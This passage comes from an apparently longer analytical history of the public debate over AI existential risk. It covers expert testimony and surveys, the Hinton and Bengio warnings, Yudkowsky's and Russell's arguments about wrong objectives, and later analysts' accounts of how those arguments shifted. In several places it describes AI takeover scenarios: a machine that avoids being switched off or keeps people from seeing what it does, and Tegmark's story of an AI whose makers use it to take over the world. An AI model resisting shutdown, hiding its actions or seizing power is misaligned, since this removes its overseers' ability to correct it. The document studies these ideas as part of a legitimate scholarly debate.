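The thesis also complicates the advice to bring in more specialists. Galanos interviewed 25 specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They worried that hype would hurt their research by leading people to expect or fear more than it could deliver. Many also admitted making slightly exaggerated promises to win funding. AI has twice gone through "winters", when disappointed funders withdrew their money, so researchers have reasons to oversell the benefits of their work and to resent anyone who frightens the public. Policymakers who consult them get expertise that Hawking lacked, but from people who, unlike him, have a professional stake in how the public sees AI.

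### An open letter and a list

The first organised reply to the critics came in January 2015, when FLI published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. Hawking and Musk signed it, but so did many people in the field, including Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig, and three researchers whose work on neural networks had started the current AI boom (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun). DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed, as Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* noted that year.

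The letter made it hard to maintain that only outsiders cared about AI safety, but it was mild. The signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to ensure that it did what people wanted. They did not say that AI might kill everyone, so LeCun, who later ridiculed that idea, could sign without contradicting himself. The signatures show that leading researchers considered safety research respectable, which they had not clearly said before, but not that they shared Hawking's fear.

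The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes a later meeting that FLI organised at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, attended by LeCun and other leading researchers. The meeting was private, which may help explain why Galanos found so few experts in the press even though FLI had no trouble finding them.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the Slate Star Codex post because he thought critics kept changing their demands. He recalled that in 2007 people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke, he said, people wanted real experts instead. He complained that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Ng and LeCun, and compiled a list of prestigious AI researchers on the other side.

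Alexander found ten living researchers and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Some were excellent examples. David McAllester, a professor who influenced the program behind the chess computer Deep Blue, called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, said that human-level AIs "will not be under our control". Other names were weaker, because Alexander included anyone who had made strong statements about either extreme risk or a singularity coming soon. Hans Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity and welcomed the prospect. Jürgen Schmidhuber said only that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable".

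Ten names refute the claim that no real expert was worried, but they don't show how common the worry was. Alexander wrote that sceptics mainly made two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research was idiotic. He said that he and the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both, so he did not think there were two warring camps. That agreement has since broken down, as some of the most eminent researchers now support a ban on superintelligence.

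### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni tried to replace anecdotes with numbers. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for long and significant contributions to AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 per cent:

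| Answer | Share of replies | Approximate number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5 per cent of the fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *MIT Technology Review* published his article in September under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI threatened humanity.

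Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. They added that the headline could just as well have said that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also argued that a distant date was no reason to ignore the risk, since people do not ignore climate change just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

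Their criticism of the poll is correct, but their own evidence was thin. They cited a survey in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had questioned the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But only 29 replied, so this may have been about 15 people, and a bad outcome need not mean extinction. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, gave more of the results in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum. On average, these researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent and the chance of an "on balance good" outcome, which they thought most likely, at 40 per cent.

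Etzioni answered in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend his argument that because superintelligence was far off, it posed no threat.

### What larger surveys found

AI Impacts, which has old ties to MIRI, ran three larger surveys that did ask about danger. It invited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and in 2023 it expanded from two venues to six.

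| Survey | Whom the organisers asked | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, including the 100 most-cited researchers | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 1,634 conference authors | 352 (22%) | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 5% (median) |
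| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% (median) |

The dates are not strictly comparable because AI Impacts set a much higher standard. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In all four surveys, an "extremely bad" outcome meant something like human extinction.

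Small changes in wording produced large changes in the answers. In 2023 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. But when AI Impacts asked about machines that could fully automate every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116. One set of respondents put the median chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5 per cent. Another set was asked about the same outcomes resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and gave 10 per cent. These outcomes cannot be more likely to result from one cause than from all causes together, so many of these figures must be rough guesses. Alexander thought the 2016 answers mostly showed that researchers were very unsure, and wrote in Slate Star Codex that "everything they say contradicts each other and quite often themselves".

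Critics also questioned the survey samples. Galanos (2019) called the data behind Bostrom's book suspicious in terms of expertise in a talk abstract, *AI hype and experts*. The criticism has some merit, because one of the four groups surveyed had attended conferences on general AI, and people who work on general AI may be predisposed to expect it soon. That group replied at about twice the overall rate and typically predicted earlier dates. The AI Impacts surveys drew on a much wider range of researchers, but about 85 per cent of those contacted in 2023 did not answer, and nobody knows whether worried researchers were more or less likely to reply than unworried ones. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the organisers had still left out conferences on AI and ethics.

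Even with these flaws, the surveys are hard to reconcile with the picture Calo and Ford gave. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, though most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Only a very odd pattern of non-response could produce those figures in a field with no serious worries. However, the answers are three years old and predate much of what current AI systems can do.

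Muehlhauser had already warned in 2014 against relying too heavily on surveys, including the one that helped his side. He wrote that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at long-term forecasting. He thought people should distrust confident claims that human-level AI was either near or far away.

### When testimony is evidence

A scientist's opinion is evidence for a claim if the scientist is more likely to express it when the claim is true than when it is false. If a scientist is twice as likely to warn about AI when the danger is real as when it is not, the warning should double a listener's odds that the danger is real. A listener who began with odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10 per cent) would move to 2 to 9 (about 18 per cent).

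Four endorsers who each double the odds can together raise them 16-fold (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), but only if each reached the view separately. If all four are repeating one source, the listener has heard one opinion, and the odds should only about double. Perhaps they should rise slightly more, since the other three had a chance to reject the idea and did not.

| Where four endorsers got their view | Odds multiply by | New odds, starting from 1 to 9 | New probability |
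|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent sources | 16 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Two sources, with two endorsers relying on each | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| One source | About 2 | About 2 to 9 | About 18% |

The four scientists who signed the op-ed fell between these extremes. They cited Good's argument, and Tegmark had recruited two of them. But Hawking had warned about AI in 2001, long before FLI existed, and Russell had been writing about the dangers in his textbook since 1995. Tegmark also had no reason to invite physicists who disagreed, and there are so many eminent scientists that an organiser could find four to sign almost any statement. The four names alone therefore deserved little weight. The same is true of articles that offered only quotes from Ng and LeCun. Sceptics also borrowed from each other. Brooks (2017), for example, praised Etzioni for arguing against "the hysteria".

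Whether a speaker was qualified depended on the question. Hawking's expertise was highly relevant to whether the laws of physics allow a machine to outthink a brain, but barely relevant to how soon anyone would build one. Russell was better placed to judge whether engineers could specify a machine's goals correctly. He also published his reasoning, including a mathematical analysis of whether a machine would let people switch it off, so readers who could follow it did not need to rely on his reputation.

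### Hinton and Bengio change the argument

In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had helped develop the method used to train most neural networks, and in 2012 he and two students had built the image-recognition program that set off the AI boom. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, began to warn of similar dangers that spring.

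On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Unlike FLI's 2015 letter, the statement mentioned extinction, so nobody could sign it merely to support useful research.

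Brooks's remark that the people giving warnings did not work in AI was now out of date. Hinton's testimony was also better evidence than another warning from Hawking would have been, because Hinton had changed his mind and given up a job at a company that profited from AI. But his and Bengio's warnings were not fully independent confirmation, since the two had worked in the same small community for decades and by 2023 had both heard Bostrom's and Russell's arguments many times. Building neural networks also had not made either of them an expert on how societies would respond.

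Others in the field disagreed about the danger. The Living Library reproduces an account of the split, in which LeCun called the warnings of doom "preposterously ridiculous" and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called them "an absurd use of our time". LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, so comparing prizes could no longer settle the dispute over expertise. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence for the danger than there had been in 1950, and that "ghost stories are contagious". Her objection was about evidence, so it would have applied equally to Hawking and Hinton.

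Other critics questioned the speakers' motives. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, argued that AI companies used existential risk to draw attention away from the harm their products were already doing. Critics had said a few years earlier that the people giving warnings were too far from the industry, but now they objected that some were too close to it. Company executives did have an interest in diverting attention, but this doesn't explain well why Hinton, who had just left Google, or Russell, who had been saying much the same for a decade, gave warnings.

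In the abstract for a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos still says that Hawking and Musk had "little to no AI programming knowledge", but gives Hinton a different role. Neural-network researchers had once avoided the label "AI", and Galanos suggests that Hinton's return to it, together with his warnings, helped make their approach synonymous with the whole field. This might explain why people listened to Hinton, but it doesn't show whether he was right.

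### Mars, icebergs and the low bar

In 2015, Ng had also raised an objection that did not depend on who was speaking. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not yet know how to do anything productive about it. He repeated the comparison. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported it from a conference, and Stanford GSB (2017) quoted it again, along with his complaint that hype about evil AI was hiding the more serious problem of lost jobs.

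The comparison works only if people can see the problem coming. Settlers on Mars would have decades to act as they watched their numbers grow, whereas an intelligence explosion might leave very little time. Ng also admitted that he did not know when dangerous AI might arrive, and his interviewer noticed that he avoided a question about the next 40 years. Muehlhauser had answered a similar point two months earlier. He expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but he thought the research needed to make it safe might take several decades and so should not be put off.

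In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, answered in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors already apply this rule when they examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Captains should likewise slow down for icebergs even when they will probably not hit one.

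Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and Price suggested, as a very crude standard, that the acceptable risk to the whole species should be no higher. An AI researcher who is 99 per cent sure that AI will not cause extinction still leaves a 1 per cent risk, which is 100,000 times that limit. Price therefore advised people to be sceptical of experts who dismissed the danger too readily, even if they worked in AI, because they would need to be almost certain and few had explained how they could be.

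Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued against this kind of reasoning in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay prompted by the extinction statement. They compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. They argued that anyone who reasons this way must drop everything else for the sake of a remote possibility. Societies don't do that for asteroids, which have caused mass extinctions before, because money and attention are limited.

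They also argued that extinction was very unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which would give a superintelligence good reason to keep them alive. That would change only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to data centres, and each step in that direction would give people a chance to notice and intervene. This is a much better argument than a remark about somebody's qualifications. Its weakness is that it assumes the machine would let people see what it was doing. According to Russell, a capable machine with the wrong goal would have an incentive to prevent people from stopping it.

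Price and his opponents disagree less than they seem to. Richards and colleagues support some research into unlikely extinction events and object only to making AI extinction a global priority. Price's rule shows that the risk deserves attention, but not how much, because that depends on the probability. A 5 per cent chance of extinction would justify an enormous effort, but a one-in-a-trillion chance would not. The comparison to Pascal's wager is fair for a probability that small, but poor for the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys. Price's low bar means that an expert has to prove much more to dismiss the danger than to justify investigating it, but estimating the probability still requires expertise.

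### Where the critics stand in 2026

Hinton and Bengio headed the signatories of FLI's statement of October 2025, which Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, also signed. Harry and Bannon have no more expertise in AI than Hawking had, but this mattered less because they were supporting some of the most eminent people in the field. The statement also demands broad scientific agreement before anyone lifts the ban, which would in effect give experts a veto, and judging by the past decade, they might never agree.

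Brooks has hardly changed his view. *best thing i read this week* (2025), an October blog post, quotes him as saying that artificial general intelligence "could be 300 years away" because researchers may be working with "the wrong kind of stuff". He compared them to Isaac Newton, who failed at alchemy because turning one element into another takes nuclear physics, which nobody knew about yet. In *The Myth Buster*, he added that the rush into language models might be leading researchers to abandon other promising work. His forecasts look much worse than they did in 2014. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, which is well beyond the lizard-level AI he hoped for by the 2040s. He could reply that these systems still have no intentions of their own, but a system can do a great deal of damage without them.

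Etzioni said what would change his mind. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's summary of his 2020 essay, lists his "canaries in a coal mine", signs that human-level AI was getting close. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success at limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. By his own list, people should now be paying attention, because language models have solved those puzzles and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. Language models have also passed versions of the full Turing test, which he thought would come too late to serve as a warning.

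In Britain, sceptics and worried researchers now treat each other as parties to a scientific disagreement. On 29 January, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer who has worked on neural networks for decades, put general AI at only the lowest of five levels, equal to an unskilled person. That rating already looked too low for the systems then in use. But he described the route to superintelligence as a matter of debate within AI research, and cited Hinton as an expert who thought superintelligence was much closer.

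Specialists also take part in the policy discussions from which Galanos found them missing. A senior researcher from LawZero, a safety organisation that Bengio founded, gave evidence to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Another witness, Kay Firth-Butterfield, recalled that in 2014 "probably only Stephen Hawking and a few of us" were thinking about such issues.

Some recent critics distrust the specialists themselves. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, and attributes them to vague theory, the researchers' own worldviews and the temptation to profit from the excitement. Brooks thought people should trust those who worked in AI because they knew how hard it was, but Grba sees that closeness to the work as one reason to doubt their forecasts.

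## How the public arguments changed

The warnings from Hawking, Rees and Russell differed in some ways from those Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had given earlier. After 2014 the best-known warnings no longer came with promises of immortality, and several mentioned jobs or weapons. But they continued for some time to include the intelligence explosion, an idea closely tied to the singularitarians. Russell's main theme, the danger of a capable machine with the wrong goal, had also appeared in a chapter Yudkowsky published in 2008.

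### Yudkowsky's argument in 2008

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He had already made the argument in a draft dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). He began by saying that the greatest danger of AI is "that people conclude too early that they understand it". He argued that people expect a thinking machine to be kind or to rebel because they imagine it as a sort of person, when its motives would depend on how its makers had built it.

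He described two ways of getting those motives wrong. The makers might choose a goal that would be bad even if the machine achieved it, or the machine might learn a different goal from the one they meant. He illustrated the second with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on their photographs but failed on new ones. The photographers happened to have taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, but researchers have since documented many real mistakes of the same kind.

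Another example came from the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who had suggested teaching machines to value human happiness by showing them smiling faces. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might then cover everything within reach with microscopic pictures of smiles. It would not have to hate anyone to do this, he wrote, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

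Yudkowsky also discussed a premise that I. J. Good had left out of his argument for an intelligence explosion. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each split atom causes more than one other to split, on average. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements of the same size, the rate of improvement will fall to about 1/400 of its original level after 10,000 rounds. If the figure is 1.0006, the rate will grow about 400-fold. An AI might therefore improve slowly for years and then start improving rapidly after a very small change in its design.

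The arithmetic is right, and it explains why Yudkowsky expected little warning. But it does not show that real AI research is near this threshold, or that a machine would stay above it after making the easy improvements.

He thought any plan that required everyone in the world to cooperate would fail, so he preferred tasks that one group with enough talent and money could finish alone. Building a friendly AI seemed like such a task, because the first machine to take off might be able to stop dangerous ones from following. This plan required almost nothing from governments or the general public.

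Late in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky online about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. The postscript to the book of their debate opens with Hanson's essay "We Agree: Get Froze", which recommends cryonics, the freezing of people's bodies after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

### Nine texts compared

The table puts nine texts in order of date. The entry for the January 2015 letter includes the research document that came with it.

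| Text | Intelligence explosion | Wrong objectives | Post-human hopes | Near-term harms | Date for advanced AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | Yes | In passing | Central | Few from AI | Human level by 2029, singularity in the mid-2040s | Narrow restrictions, defensive technology and open markets |
| Yudkowsky's chapter, 2008 | Yes | Yes | A side issue | No | None | Work out how to build a friendly AI first |
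| The 2014 op-ed, April | Yes | No | No | Weapons, jobs | None | More research and thought |
| Russell's Edge essay, November 2014 | No | Yes | No | No | None | Redirect the field towards aligned AI |
| Hawking's BBC interview, December 2014 | Yes | No | No | No | None | None |
| Open letter, January 2015 | An open question | Yes | No | Jobs, weapons, privacy, legal liability | None | Research on "robust and beneficial" AI |
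| Hawking's written answers, October 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Inequality | He declined to give one | Start research now |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | No | No | No | None | Make the risk a global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No | No | No | Lost jobs and freedoms | Companies' own aim of the coming decade | A ban until it is safe and the public agrees |

None of the seven texts from 2014 onwards contains post-human hopes. The comparison with Kurzweil is a little unfair, because he had more than 600 pages and the BBC quoted only a few sentences from Hawking. Hawking is a fairer test, since he gave press interviews about AI in both 2001 and 2014. In 2001 he advised connecting brains to computers. He did not repeat that advice in the remarks the BBC published in 2014, although it would have taken only one sentence.

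Kurzweil's precise dates also disappeared, but that change owed little to the scientists, since Yudkowsky had already refused to give any. The proposed remedy changed too. Yudkowsky wanted a small team to build a friendly AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. The op-ed in The Independent said "all of us" should think about what we could do. The 2015 letter was about the work of a whole scientific field, and by 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted a ban, which only governments could enforce.

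Yudkowsky had presented the intelligence explosion and the problem of a machine with the wrong goal as parts of one argument. The op-ed included only the explosion, and Russell's essay included only the wrong goal. Hawking combined the two in the answers that Tegmark reprinted in October 2015, and by then his argument was much closer to Yudkowsky's than the op-ed's had been.

The argument in Russell's essay was also familiar to Yudkowsky's readers. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes its central passage, in which he said the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. As in Yudkowsky's chapter, the danger came from a badly chosen goal, not malice.

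In the Less Wrong thread *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, one reader was struck that Russell, a mainstream researcher, was saying something so close to MIRI's view. The reader thought MIRI deserved praise for saying it "before it was respectable", even if Russell had reached the view without MIRI's help. Another reader suggested that MIRI should separate the problem entirely from the fate of humanity. This reader argued that a company with self-rewriting share-trading software would pay to know that the software would keep trying to make money after rewriting itself, and would find an institute that studied this more attractive than one devoted to existential risk.

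### From tiny smiles to a vacuum cleaner

The research document attached to the 2015 letter presented the problem much as that reader had recommended. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) began *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with short-term questions, including how automation would affect wages, who should be liable for accidents with self-driving cars, and whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, they wrote, the makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits".

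Establishment scientists introduced the problem of wrong objectives with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from Russell's textbook. If its goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly tip the dirt out and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. This is the same mistake as Hibbard's smiles, because in both the machine maximises a measurement instead of what its makers cared about. But the vacuum cleaner's problem is an ordinary engineering fault, so an AI researcher could accept the example without believing in superintelligence.

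Examples like this are better evidence for the long-term worry than weapons or unemployment, because they involve the same mechanism. But an owner can switch off a vacuum cleaner and correct its goal, so anyone arguing from household robots to human extinction has to show why people could not do the same with a superintelligence. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discussed this under the heading of control and explained that a machine with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off.

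Press coverage did mention short-term harms. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed coverage of the letter by the BBC, CNBC, the *Telegraph* and others. The Register (2015), a British technology news site, reported that the paper attached to the letter included inequality and unemployment among the possible effects of AI.

Russell used the same order in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. In *Book Review* (2020) on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander noted that Russell mentions the "weird scenarios" without dwelling on them. Russell starts with Facebook, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, shows that these systems go wrong by doing what people told them to rather than what people wanted, and then says that superintelligent systems will have the same problem.

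Russell also credited different predecessors when he wrote for the public. His textbook cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but his 2016 reply to Etzioni in *MIT Technology Review*, written with Dafoe, credited Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960. Wiener did come first, and crediting him also gave the argument a founder from MIT with no connection to the singularity.

### The intelligence explosion after 2014

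The op-ed and the BBC interview, which made Hawking the face of the subject, both drew on the idea of the singularity. The op-ed named Good and Vinge, and Hawking's remarks to the BBC summarized Good's idea. Arguments about an AI's goals became prominent only in Russell's essay and in Hawking's later, less famous answers. This is evidence against the view that establishment scientists replaced the singularity with a more sober argument.

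At least one critic saw no difference between the new warnings and the old ones. In *The Myth Of AI*, an interview for Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) responded to news reports about Hawking and Elon Musk. He said that people who had rejected religion were reinventing it, with an "end of days" and an all-powerful being they called the singularity or superintelligence. He asked people to imagine cheap drones that kill at random. He argued that it would make no difference to the victims whether teenagers or an AI controlled the drones, so society should worry about the drones rather than the AI.

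Lanier's example works for a fixed number of drones with a fixed ability to do harm. It works much less well for Russell's argument, because the quality of a machine's decisions affects how much harm it can do with the same equipment. But Lanier had understood Hawking correctly, since Hawking's published warnings up to then had been about machines overtaking people.

Two months later, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark treated the intelligence explosion as a research question in their document. They cited Good and Vinge in connection with programs that modify themselves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits a sufficiently powerful logical system's ability to prove that a similar system is reliable, so a machine could not easily check that its successor was safe. Near the end, they discussed the explosion itself and quoted a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers, which had reported "overall skepticism"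 about it but recommended more study. They cited six technical reports from MIRI in support of their research topics. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the letter that people signed, does not mention superintelligence or an explosion.

The idea of an intelligence explosion returned in 2017 in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Hanson titled his review *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, after the nickname used in his debate with Yudkowsky for an AI that suddenly improves itself. He pointed out that the book opens with a 19-page story about a small team that secretly builds an AI to program other AIs. Within five hours the AI has redesigned itself four times and become superhuman at its task. It earns money through odd jobs on the internet, and by the third day it is making animated films. Over the following months, its makers use it to take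 over the media and then the world.

Tegmark admitted that experts disagreed about whether such a takeoff was likely, and spent the rest of a chapter on slower alternatives, including cyborgs and minds copied into computers. Hanson thought the fast version was still the core of the book, because Tegmark wanted people to solve the problem of a machine's goals before any superintelligence existed. Tegmark argued that people learn from accidents with most technologies, as when they invented the fire extinguisher after fire, but cannot rely on this when a single accident might be fatal. He said this is why society spends more on the safety of nuclear reactors than on the safety of mousetraps.

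Hanson thought the case for a sudden takeoff was weak. Tegmark suspected that there was a simple, undiscovered design for a powerful mind, and that a world with several superintelligences would tend to end up with one. Hanson replied that new technologies have usually improved gradually, with rival teams close behind the leader. He also doubted that a machine could first become generally intelligent and then learn any skill. Human students mostly learn one subject at a time, and many cannot apply what they learned in a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later.

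Hanson had opposed this idea since at least 2008, so he was looking for it in the book, but the long passages he quotes support his reading. Progress since then has been closer to his picture in some ways, since language models needed enormous amounts of hardware and text, and competing companies have often stayed within months of each other. But these models transfer skills between subjects much better than his comparison with students suggested.

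The small team, the friendly AI and even the copied minds all appear in a book by the man who organised the op-ed. The book is a fairer comparison with Kurzweil than a newspaper article is, because both men were writing at book length. The older ideas no longer appeared in the scientists' short public statements, but the scientists still believed them and included them in longer works. Rees likewise continued to predict electronic successors to humanity.

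### What later analysts found

People who worked on AI safety began to study changes in their own arguments a few years later. Richard Ngo, a researcher in the field, attended an FLI conference in 2019 and was surprised by how much people's reasons for being there varied. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he listed six, of which people could accept any one and reject the others:

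| Argument | The danger |
|---|---|
| Maximisers | A superintelligence pursues a badly written goal, improves itself rapidly and prevents anyone from correcting it |
| Target loading | Nobody knows how to give a machine a chosen goal, even a good one |
| Prosaic alignment | AIs take over the economy gradually, and companies that stop to align them lose to those that don't |
| Human safety | No person or group would use so much power well for long |
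| Misuse and accidents | People use obedient AIs to build weapons, run dictatorships or take on huge projects carelessly |
| Large impact | AI will change the world so much that it is worth trying to influence how |

Ngo identified the argument about maximisers as Yudkowsky and Bostrom's main thesis. He thought a field keeping its conclusion but changing its reasons was a warning sign, since its members might have been looking for ways to justify what they already believed. But he also gave the counterexample of nuclear weapons. In the 1930s, someone could have feared them because a government might use them, one might go off by accident, they might upset world politics, or the chain reaction might be much bigger than expected. People today would take some of these reasons more seriously than others, but the worry was sound.

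In the discussion under *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo said that researchers now talked less about machines rewriting themselves and more about what happens as hardware grows. He suggested three possible causes. New people might have joined because of the old arguments and then disagreed with them. The original thinkers might have changed their minds. Or they might have held all of these views from the start and only changed their emphasis. One early participant defended the last explanation and said that he and others had feared competition between several AIs long before 2019.

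Another reply attributed the change to the success of narrow AI systems. If a machine needs 500 separate abilities to take over the world, it is hard to see how people could build them all, so a writer has to rely mostly on an intelligence explosion to explain how the machine gets them. If it needs only five, people might build them one at a time.

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) examined how the argument for AI risk changes without the assumption that AI will leap ahead suddenly. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argued that the danger comes from misaligned goals, that AI will make such a leap, and that catastrophe is therefore likely. The leap is important because it explains how one machine could overpower everyone else and why people could not learn from the failures of weaker machines. The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the concern about misaligned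 goals but dropped the leap. They argued that if companies deployed misaligned AIs throughout the economy, human values would gradually lose their influence over the future. Others worried about misuse or about wars between great powers.

Adamczewski noted that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. One reader suggested an explanation for the shift that Ngo had not listed. Plenty of people in 2010 must already have thought that the main danger of AI was bad people using it, the reader argued. The AI safety community now counted these people as members, though their views had not changed.

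Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, was more worried about the quality of the arguments than about their history. In a 2018 talk that Ngo cites, he pointed out that AI's potential to be as important as the industrial revolution is a reason to work on AI safety only if people can do something now to improve the outcome, and that people may not have been able to do so for the industrial revolution. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he supported more work on AI safety but wanted the arguments to be "much more sussed out" before he told people to leave other good causes for it.

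None of the explanations in these discussions involves Hawking, Rees or Russell. They concern researchers, who were reading one another's essays rather than the *Independent*, so they can't establish what changed for the public. They do show that the arguments kept changing after those scientists had made the subject famous.

The old arguments have survived among philosophers too. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophe, one about machines that seek power and the other, the "singularity hypothesis", about rapid progress beyond human level. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with competent machines whose goals conflict with human welfare. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats Bostrom and Tegmark as leading proponents of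 the case. Ngo later decided that most of his six arguments were aspects of one, that humans would become the second most intelligent species on Earth, which is very close to Russell's comparison with gorillas.

### Which explanations fit the dates

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the obvious alternative to the scientists as a cause of this change. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (November 2014) described the much-repeated comments by Musk and Hawking as apparently "heavily informed" by the book. This is plausible for Musk, who had recommended it on Twitter in August, but the dates don't fit for Hawking. The op-ed appeared in April, and the introduction to Lanier's interview traces the controversy to a CNBC report of 21 June, both before the book came out in July. MIRI can't have meant Hawking's BBC interview either, because it took place two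 weeks after the post.

The book therefore did not cause the op-ed, although the authors may have known the papers Bostrom had been publishing on the subject for years. Russell's interest in wrong objectives also predates the book, since his textbook discussed them by 2010. The book could have influenced how he put the argument in November 2014, when he defended Bostrom's side of the debate on Edge.

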